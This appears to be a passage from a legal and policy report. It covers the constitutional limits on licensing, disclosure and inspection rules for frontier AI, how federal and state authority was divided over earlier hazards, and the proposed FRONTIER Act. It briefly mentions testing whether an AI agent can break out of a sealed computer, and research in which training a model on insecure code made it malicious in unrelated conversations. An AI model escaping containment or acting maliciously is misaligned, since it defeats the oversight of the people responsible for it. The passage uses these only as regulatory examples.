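A developer that opposed a licensing law would probably first argue that its model is speech. Courts have heard similar arguments about ordinary software since the 1990s, when the federal government treated strong encryption programs as munitions. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, needed a license to publish one he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that his source code (the form of a program that people write and read) was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before a larger panel could decide it.

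In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York accepted that code can express ideas but still upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The order targeted what the program did on a computer, so the judges applied a more lenient test than they would have for a ban on an article.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, draw a similar line for AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody reads for their ideas. They compare weights with object code, the version of a program meant for machines. The comparison is weaker than they suggest because the Ninth Circuit panel expressly left the status of object code open, but their basic point is sound, since people download weights to run them.

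The text a model produces is harder to exclude from First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the speech of the person using the model, and note that the Constitution also protects listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail, although its foreign publishers had no First Amendment rights of their own. Developers can also argue that they choose how a model answers, much as an editor chooses what to print. In 2025 the trial judge in the Florida lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, so lawmakers should assume that the First Amendment applies when they draft a licensing law.

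### A license before release

A rule that stops speech before anyone hears it is a "prior restraint", and courts distrust such rules more than they distrust punishment afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

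A ban on publishing AI research would face that severe test. Mark and Scher doubt that the government could pass it by relying on predictions about what superintelligent systems might do. A licensing system is easier to defend because it lets officials approve a release as well as refuse it. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a theater owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. According to Mark and Scher, a licensing law that restricts speech needs clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. Courts relax these requirements when the license does not depend on the content of speech, as with permits for large events in a park.

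Judges would also ask how well the rule fits its purpose. A law that singles out speech for its content usually faces "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. "Intermediate scrutiny" requires only an important interest and a reasonably close fit. A license might require testing whether a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent and whether an agent can break out of a sealed computer. The first test evaluates the content of the model's answers, while the second evaluates conduct, so the license might have to survive strict scrutiny in part.

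Mark and Scher argue that restrictions on advanced AI could survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and the test does not demand a perfect fit. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training in peaceful dispute resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Their argument also has support in a January 2025 decision, in which the Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and gave weight to Congress's predictions about national security.

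Neither case is a close match. *Holder* concerned help given in coordination with known terrorist groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently in support of those groups. A developer that releases a model to the public has no such recipient in mind. The TikTok law depended on a foreign adversary's control of the app, and the government could not show such control over OpenAI or Anthropic.

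Developers could also argue that training a model to pass a safety test changes lawful speech. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it malicious in unrelated conversations. Training a model to refuse questions about weapons might likewise alter its answers on other subjects. They reply that the purpose of such training is to prevent catastrophic misuse, which distinguishes it from DeepSeek's model refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. That reply is persuasive for a short list of weapons and hacking tasks, but it would be much weaker if officials could refuse a license because they thought a model's answers were harmful or biased.

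A narrow licensing law would probably survive a constitutional challenge if it covered only the most capable models, required tests for a few dangerous abilities named in the statute, and set a deadline of weeks for a decision. The classified benchmark under the June 2026 security order could not simply become the standard for a mandatory license, because a developer could not tell what it had to prove and a judge would struggle to review a refusal. Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case. A ban on posting the weights looks most like a ban on publishing, but it also has the strongest justification, because nobody can recall the copies.

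### Rules that make companies speak

The First Amendment also limits laws that force people to say things. The most lenient test for such laws comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state can require a seller to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Judges disagree about whether the test applies beyond advertising and labels.

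California has lost cases over laws that required companies to disclose more than facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court treated the reports as opinions on contested political questions and applied strict scrutiny.

In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld an Oregon law requiring drug manufacturers to report information about certain drugs and their prices. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and, according to FindLaw, accepted Oregon's interests in transparency and in helping buyers negotiate. The manufacturers' trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that the panel had let the goal of correcting "information asymmetries" justify the law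 by itself. The objection has some force, because a state could claim that goal for almost any disclosure rule.

The most useful ruling for AI came on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The Ninth Circuit left in place the duty to report emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated these as factual commercial disclosures and applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* was the right test. The court held that the duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers probably fails strict scrutiny, because those emissions have too little to do with the company's own business.

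The second law required companies to report publicly on their financial risks from climate change. The court held that the whole law is probably unconstitutional. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their strategy. SB 53 contains duties of both kinds.

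| Duty under SB 53 | Closest comparison in *Sanchez* | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions | Emissions from the company's own operations | Valid |
| Report a critical safety incident | Emissions from the company's own operations | Valid |
| Publish a safety framework | None, because the company describes procedures that it chose itself | Probably valid |
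| Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk | Climate risk reports | Most vulnerable |

California could defend the risk summaries by arguing that they concern the developer's own product and report assessments it has already made. A developer would reply that an assessment of "catastrophic risk" is a forecast on a politically contested subject. The state's position would be stronger if the law required test methods and results, such as how often the model completed a hacking task, instead of a forecast.

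Evidence also mattered in *Sanchez*. The court credited studies in which mandatory reporting had cut companies' own emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, but it found no such evidence for supplier emissions. Legislators who want incident reports should therefore document how earlier reports could have prevented harm. They could start with the warnings OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack. The judges also suggested that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly. A state could similarly require developers to isolate their hacking tests from the internet, which would regulate conduct without compelling speech.

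*Sanchez* was a preliminary ruling, and any rehearing request was due by November 23 unless the court extended the deadline. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked the whole emissions law because he thought potential usefulness to investors is not enough to make emissions data commercial speech. Courts in New York and Illinois do not have to follow *Sanchez*. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to federal rules, barred regulators from requiring manufacturers to describe their products as not "conflict free".

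### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The leading First Amendment case on AI disclosure concerns training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. It does not expressly require a searchable list of the individual works in them. xAI sued in late December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and violates its Fourteenth Amendment right to due process.

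Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's challenge continues. He complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) cautions that he did not declare the law constitutional. He decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

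xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, as described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). At the hearing on November 18, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position and cited the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

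The state will probably win at this stage, because a summary of data a company has already used is more like a report of its total emissions than a climate forecast. A win would help defend SB 53's release and incident reports, but would not settle the constitutional status of its risk summaries.

### Inspectors and warrants

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor who had turned away a federal workplace safety inspector for lacking a warrant. But an agency can get such a warrant by showing that it chose the company under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the company broke the law. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company in advance.

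Inspectors need no warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. The Supreme Court has recognized four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it refused to add hotels, although cities and states had regulated them for centuries. No state had a law specific to frontier AI before 2025, so the government would have a weak case for adding it to the list. Congress should therefore give inspectors a quick way to get a warrant instead of the power to inspect without one.

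Agencies can obtain a company's records more easily than they can enter its buildings. An agency with subpoena power can demand test logs without a warrant if the company can ask a judge to narrow the demand before facing a penalty. Los Angeles lost *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because its police could arrest a hotel owner on the spot for refusing to show them the guest register. Courts have also long let agencies require regular reports from companies they regulate. A law that let California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) subpoena a developer's logs would be well within what these cases allow.

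An inspector should be able to read the logs of a developer's own tests without a warrant, but a demand for thousands of customers' chats would invite a serious constitutional challenge. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that investigators generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, and a chat history can reveal at least as much.

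### Trade secrets

Developers will also object that inspection and disclosure expose their trade secrets, which can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about pesticide data a company gave the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it revealed data it had promised by statute to keep secret, but owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing the agency could disclose them.

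The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to Oregon's drug-price law, which lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. The judges weighed the company's reasonable expectations, the economic effect and the character of the government's action. They rejected the claim that every such disclosure would be a taking, partly because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public interest exception. PhRMA argues that under this reasoning manufacturers could never win such a claim.

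xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Judge Bernal accepted that the company faced a credible threat of enforcement and could sue. But its takings claim was too abstract, as PPC Land explains, because it had to show that the specific information the law demanded qualified as a trade secret.

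Audits carry less risk of a taking than publication does, since a secret remains secret after an auditor has read it under a duty of confidence. Illinois's SB 315 adds protection by letting the company keep the documents on its premises. A successful takings claim usually leads to compensation and leaves the law in force, but compensation for a rule that exposed a leading developer's training methods could be very large.

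### Judgments by private auditors

If a law relies on private auditors, as SB 315 does, developers could also object that it gives government power to private parties. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge, 6 to 3, to a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. Telecommunications companies pay for the fund, and a private nonprofit estimates how much money it needs. The Court held that this was lawful because the nonprofit only advises the Federal Communications Commission, which itself sets what the companies pay.

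Congress may not let a private body regulate others on its own. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed the largest coal producers, with the miners' agreement, to fix wages and hours for their competitors. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a statute under which a private authority wrote safety rules for horse racing that the FTC had little power to reject. Congress then let the FTC change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law the following year.

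An auditor who reports on whether a company followed its own framework is well within these limits, because the Illinois attorney general decides whether to sue and a judge decides whether the company broke the law. The constitutional risk would be greater if a company could release a model only with a private certificate. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring an agency to approve the auditor's standards and review its refusals.

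The federal limit on delegating power does not apply to state legislatures, although many state constitutions contain a similar one. States must still respect due process, which becomes a problem when a private regulator has a financial stake in its decisions. An auditing body controlled by leading developers would be an obvious target for a due process challenge if it had the power to keep a smaller rival off the market.

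### Limits on a new federal regulator

A federal AI agency would need a statute that clearly grants its powers, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law and are skeptical when an agency claims sweeping powers under an old one. The statute must also tell companies what it forbids. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out findings against broadcasters over fleeting expletives and brief nudity because the FCC had not given them fair notice of its stricter policy. Judges usually tolerate broad language in civil business regulation, so a ban on models that create an "unreasonable risk" could survive if the agency issued rules explaining it. A licensing law that affected speech would need to be more precise.

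Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935, and it approved a fairly loose standard in *Consumers' Research*, though three justices dissented, favoring a stricter test. An instruction to prevent AI models from causing mass casualties through named weapons or cyberattacks should satisfy the current majority, while one to license AI "in the public interest" would be easier to challenge.

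Independence from the president is now the hardest feature for Congress to give an AI regulator. For decades, members of agencies such as the FTC served fixed terms, and a president could remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that this protection is unconstitutional for the FTC. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing private parties, and an AI regulator would do most or all of these things.

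The Court made an exception the same day for the Federal Reserve, because of its distinct history. It held that the administration had failed to let a Fed governor argue her case before removing her, a ruling that *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls narrow. A new AI commission could not claim a comparable history.

The loss of independence matters because a president who wanted a model released could dismiss the officials who refused it a license. The Congressional Research Service lists some remaining protections, such as Senate confirmation, quorum requirements and supermajority votes. These slow an agency down, which is a serious drawback when a developer plans to release a model within a week. If the license counts as a restraint on speech, the agency also cannot block the release indefinitely while it waits for enough votes. Judicial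 review is a better safeguard because the president cannot dismiss a judge.

*Slaughter* does not restrict the states, because it rests on the part of the Constitution that creates the presidency. California's governor appoints the state's utilities commissioners but cannot dismiss them. The legislature can dismiss them only for specified misconduct and by a two-thirds vote in each house. A state could give an AI commission similar protection, but it would lack the NSA's classified knowledge.

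### Which kind of rule is safest

Inspection and audit carry the least legal risk. The objections mostly concern procedure and have familiar solutions: a warrant, a subpoena that a judge can narrow, a duty of confidentiality, and an agency that makes the final decision. If a court finds one inspection unlawful, officials can usually get a warrant and return.

Disclosure requirements are the next most likely to survive a constitutional challenge, but their chances depend heavily on whether they compel facts or forecasts. Requirements to report incidents and basic facts about a model are nearly as safe as inspection. A duty to publish judgments about catastrophic risk could fail under *Sanchez*, and the Supreme Court might also reject the Ninth Circuit's more lenient treatment of factual disclosures.

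Licensing is the most legally risky of the three, though a narrow license would probably survive a challenge. It is unclear whether a model counts as speech, courts might apply strict scrutiny, and a single court order could suspend the whole licensing system during a lawsuit. Developers would also have a strong incentive to sue, since each week of delay could cost them far more than writing a disclosure report.

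Congress could still enact licensing, disclosure and inspection rules together, but it should write each one to work without the others. The California emissions law provides that its valid parts survive if a court strikes down the rest, yet the Ninth Circuit still asked the trial judge to decide whether the parts can be separated. If he finds that they can't, companies could escape even the reporting duties that the appeals court left in place.

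## How other hazards were divided between Washington and the states

Within these constitutional limits, Congress can divide responsibility for a hazard with the states almost however it likes. It has given federal regulators sole authority over nuclear safety, shared the regulation of industrial chemicals with the states, added federal security rules for chemical plants to the states' own, and never passed a general law on data breaches.

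### Nuclear power

Washington acted first on nuclear power because the federal government had developed the technology for a weapon. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made that technology a government monopoly. In 1954 Congress let private companies run reactors under federal licenses, and in 1959 it let states take over the licensing of some radioactive materials, such as those used in hospitals. Congress kept reactor safety under federal regulators but preserved the states' power to regulate nuclear plants for reasons other than radiation safety.

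Minnesota soon tested that line by setting limits on one plant's radioactive releases that were far stricter than the federal limits, and a federal appeals court struck them down in 1971. A 1976 California law barred new plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the most radioactive waste. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the law because California gave an economic reason for it. The state was concerned that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down while its customers were still paying for it. The Court said a ban based on fear of radiation would have been invalid.

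The following year, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* addressed lawsuits under state law over nuclear injuries. Karen Silkwood worked at an Oklahoma plant that made plutonium fuel, and in 1974 plutonium contaminated her and her apartment. She died in a car crash soon afterward, and a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages for the contamination. The Court held, 5 to 4, that federal law did not rule out such an award, because Congress had assumed that victims could still sue under state law. Oklahoma juries could therefore punish carelessness at nuclear plants, even though the state's regulators had no power to prevent it.

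This division has lasted, but it forces judges to ask why a state acted. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that could have closed the Vermont Yankee plant, because it concluded that legislators had passed them out of concern about radiation. Federal control also produced expertise. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, which few states could match. It adds that critics say the commission has slowed innovation far more than safety requires.

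### Industrial chemicals

Congress also legislated early on industrial chemicals, but the law was weak and states passed their own restrictions. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict dangerous chemicals. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, and the EPA then largely stopped trying to restrict chemicals already on the market. States acted instead, with California banning two kinds of flame retardant in 2003. Manufacturers facing a growing number of state bans came to want a stronger federal law, and Congress passed one in 2016.

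The 2016 reform includes a temporary pause on new state restrictions, which works as follows:

1. The EPA designates a chemical as a high priority and starts to evaluate its risks.
2. Within six months, the agency publishes the list of uses it will examine. From that day, states may not adopt new restrictions on those uses, though they can keep enforcing the ones they have.
3. The pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or its deadline passes, whichever comes first. The agency has three years from the start and can take six more months, so a pause lasts about three years at most.
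4. If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule. States can act in the meantime, but the federal rule generally displaces their restrictions on the same uses once it takes effect. A finding that a use is safe enough also displaces them.

States kept a good deal of power over chemicals. State restrictions from before April 22, 2016, remain in force, and so do state requirements to report or monitor a chemical, unless federal law already requires the same information. A state can also ask the EPA for a waiver.

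The EPA designated its first 20 high-priority chemicals in December 2019 but had not finished evaluating any of them by the final deadline in mid-2023. The pause therefore expired, and states could act again. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (Marrapese 2026) describes an "expanding universe" of state restrictions.

Federal rules have also remained vulnerable in court. In September 2026 the same appeals court that had rejected the asbestos ban threw out a 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, according to National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026). That should also let states regulate the solvent again, since the federal rule that would have displaced state rules is gone. Congress held hearings on changes to the act in 2026 but postponed the changes as the midterm elections approached, National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*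 (2026) reports.

### Chemical plant security

New Jersey acted first on protecting chemical plants from terrorists. It published security guidelines in September 2003 and made them mandatory for certain plants in November 2005, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Security at Chemical and Petroleum Facilities*. About 40 of the most dangerous plants also had to consider safer materials and processes. A week after the guidelines became mandatory, the Senate took up a bill, which the chemical industry endorsed, that would have barred states from exceeding the federal standard, Governing reported.

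That bill did not become law. In 2006 Congress instead gave the Department of Homeland Security power over plant security in a spending bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*, the department claimed in its first rule that the rule might displace future state rules. New Jersey's members of Congress objected, and Congress then limited preemption to cases of "actual conflict" (Congressional Research Service, 2009). In 2008 New Jersey extended its safety reviews to every plant handling extremely hazardous substances and required new ones every five years (Claims Journal, *N.J. Mandates Safety Reviews for Facilities with Hazardous Chemicals*, 2008). A 2014 statute, 6 U.S.C. § 626, kept the "actual conflict" limit and allowed states to set stricter standards than the federal ones.

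The federal program, which CISA ran in its later years, ended in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that Congress had not revived it by mid-November 2026.

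*Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the effects of losing the program. The program had required about 3,200 high-risk plants to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. CISA now offers only voluntary help, and its staff for this work fell from 214 to 52 in a year. It no longer has the means to identify high-risk plants.

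Companies told GAO that the worst loss was losing the check of workers and visitors against the federal terrorist watchlist. The program was vetting about 500,000 people when it ended, and it had identified 13 people on the list over its lifetime. Plant owners cannot see the list themselves. GAO recommended voluntary checks, but the department disagreed.

New Jersey's rules did not depend on the federal program and remain in place. In a state with no such rules, the owner of a plant now largely decides how secure it should be.

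### Data breaches

California also acted first on data breaches. Since July 2003 it has required companies to tell residents when an intruder obtains certain unencrypted personal information about them. The law first had a national effect in 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. Officials in other states demanded the same for their own residents, and the company eventually notified about 145,000 people nationwide. Other states then passed similar laws, and in 2018 Alabama became the last to do so.

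Congress has passed data breach notification rules for health records, and federal regulators have written others for banks, but no general federal statute has replaced the state laws. Businesses wanted a single national standard, while state attorneys general opposed any federal law that would weaken their states' laws. Companies also learned to comply with differing state laws, which reduced the pressure for a compromise, though they still duplicate some legal work. Florida generally gives a company 30 days to notify people and Texas gives it 60, so a company with customers in both states can meet the Florida deadline for everyone.

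### Bullock's argument from history

*AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) argues from the history of earlier technologies that Congress should displace state AI laws in fairly narrow pieces, over a period of years, once experience has shown which ones cause trouble. Congress stopped states from regulating airline rates, routes and services in 1978, after the federal and state governments had gained decades of experience with air travel. The act left in place state rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning and many other matters.

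His other main example is electricity, which reached American homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it at first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales in 1935, after courts ruled that states could not regulate them. A legislator in 1890 could not have divided authority this way, because power stations then had to be within a few miles of their customers.

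Bullock contrasts this history with a 2025 proposal to bar most state AI laws for ten years without any federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Hung (2026) takes a similar view of the proposal, drawing on telecommunications, autonomous vehicles and data privacy. Bullock recommends that any preemption match the scope of a new federal policy and last about two years. He accepts that some bad state laws will take effect in the meantime, but thinks they will strengthen the case for preempting them.

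As a supporting example, Fu and Phillips-Robins cite Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food. It took effect in 2016, and less than a month later President Obama signed a weaker federal standard that replaced it.

Nuclear power only partly fits his rule, because Congress reserved reactor safety for federal regulators before the states had much experience with reactors. It does fit his more modest claim that preemption has always followed a federal decision about how to regulate.

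The Cato Institute cites the early internet as a counterexample. Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 prevented a patchwork of state laws. Bullock can accept the tax law because it covered a narrow, well-understood subject. Section 230 is harder for him to explain because it came early, applied broadly and helped the industry grow. But it also illustrates his worry about early choices, since Congress has rarely changed it despite decades of complaints from both parties.

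The best objection to Bullock is that the effects of state experiments with frontier AI do not stay inside the state. A developer normally trains a model once for the whole country, whereas electricity rules in Ohio did not change the current in Indiana. If one state's rule changes how a model behaves, the model changes for residents of every other state too, and nobody can compare states with the rule to states without it. An article in Lawfare adds that laws tend to stay on the books, so a failed experiment may never end. Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that letting large states govern non-residents this way violates the equality of the states.

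The objection is much stronger against state rules on how to train a model than against disclosure rules, because Ohioans lose nothing when California makes a developer publish its safety plan. Events since 2025 also support Bullock's view of what states can teach. California's incident reporting rule missed the Hugging Face attack in its first year, which gives Congress a mistake to avoid. Colorado replaced its AI act before the original took effect, which shows that states can correct themselves. Bullock's approach depends most on Congress being able to act once the lesson is clear, and the history of data breach laws is discouraging.

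### How well the precedents fit frontier AI

| | Regulated companies | Pace of change | Can one state keep the hazard out? | Who knows most about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | A handful | Months | Partly for a chatbot, hardly at all for downloadable weights | Developers, except for classified threats |
| Nuclear power | A few dozen | Decades | Yes, by refusing a plant on economic grounds | At first the federal government |
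| Industrial chemicals | Thousands | Years | Partly, by banning sales | Manufacturers |
| Chemical plant security | About 3,200 high-risk plants | Years | Yes, because a plant stays where it is | Owners, except for the terrorist watchlist |
| Data breaches | Nearly every company | Fast attacks, but a simple duty | No | The company that lost the data |

Nuclear power looks like the closest match because there are so few frontier AI developers that a single federal regulator could know each of them well. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal authority is strongest for model development. The nuclear division also suggests that states could still let victims sue, as in *Silkwood*, and decide where data centers go and how much power they draw, as California did with reactors.

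*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that preempting state rules on model development would be narrow because few companies train frontier models and few state laws regulate that work. That count is right, but those few laws include the main state protections against catastrophic risk. A preemption clause could therefore be narrow by Bullock's standard and still remove nearly everything in SB 53.

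The main reason not to copy the chemicals law directly is that AI changes quickly, and a three-year pause would outlast several generations of models. The law's trigger is worth copying, however, because states must wait only after the federal agency has started work, and they regain their power if it misses its deadline. Bullock's two-year window would run whether or not a federal agency did anything. A pause of a few weeks while federal testers examined a particular model would be more sensible, and state reporting duties could continue throughout.

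Software crosses borders more easily than any of the other hazards. New Jersey could require a plant in Newark to build a better fence, but it has no similar power over a laboratory in Texas or China. State data breach laws work despite this because a company can follow 50 notification laws by sending slightly different letters. The same approach should work for publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, but it would work badly for rules on training, which Congress should set. Even a federal rule would not reach a foreign developer that posts its model weights online.

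The nuclear comparison fails on expertise, because government scientists knew more about reactors than anyone else in 1954, while developers know the most about frontier models today. Chemicals are a better comparison, since manufacturers also know their products best. Since 2016 the EPA has been able to order a manufacturer to test a chemical, but no federal agency has a comparable power designed for AI models. Bommasani and colleagues recommend drawing on industry's knowledge and independently checking its safety claims.

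The federal government has one kind of information that neither states nor developers can replace, such as the terrorist watchlist and the NSA's classified benchmark. If federal testing of AI models ended as the chemical plant program did, SB 53 would still require developers to publish their own assessments, but California could not test models against that benchmark. A clause that preserves state law would therefore protect disclosure if the federal program failed, but not the classified testing, which needs an agency with a permanent statute and reliable funding.

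## Proposals in Congress for dividing authority

In 2025 members of Congress tried to block state regulation of AI and proposed no federal rules to replace it. The main House bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would impose federal duties on developers and bar states from regulating the same subjects. None of these proposals has become law, and the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors have not agreed on a rewrite that would leave the states more power.

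### From a moratorium to a federal bill

The first attempt, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). House Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December because they lacked the votes. Trump signed the preemption order days later.

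On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, their zoning power and control over their own use of AI. The framework opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported that House Republican leaders endorsed the framework at once, but a law would also need Democratic votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

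Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sought those votes on June 4 with a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. It would also write CAISI into law and give it $300 million over three years.

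In exchange, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate what happens after a developer deploys a model. The ban on state laws and the federal transparency and audit duties would both expire after three years.

Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and the consumer group Public Citizen objected to its preemption clause, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety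 so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause.

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It keeps the June draft's part on frontier safety and drops its provisions on the workforce, research and whistleblowers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

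The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The dollar thresholds cover a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release, and report critical safety incidents |
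| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department, and send it regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed auditor |

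Counting development spending fixes a weakness in the state laws, which impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that spent $3 billion on training and earned $60 million over three years would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A laboratory with no product to sell would still avoid those duties, however much it spent.

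The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

The safety framework resembles California's, except that the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements, so a company could not comply by writing a vague framework.

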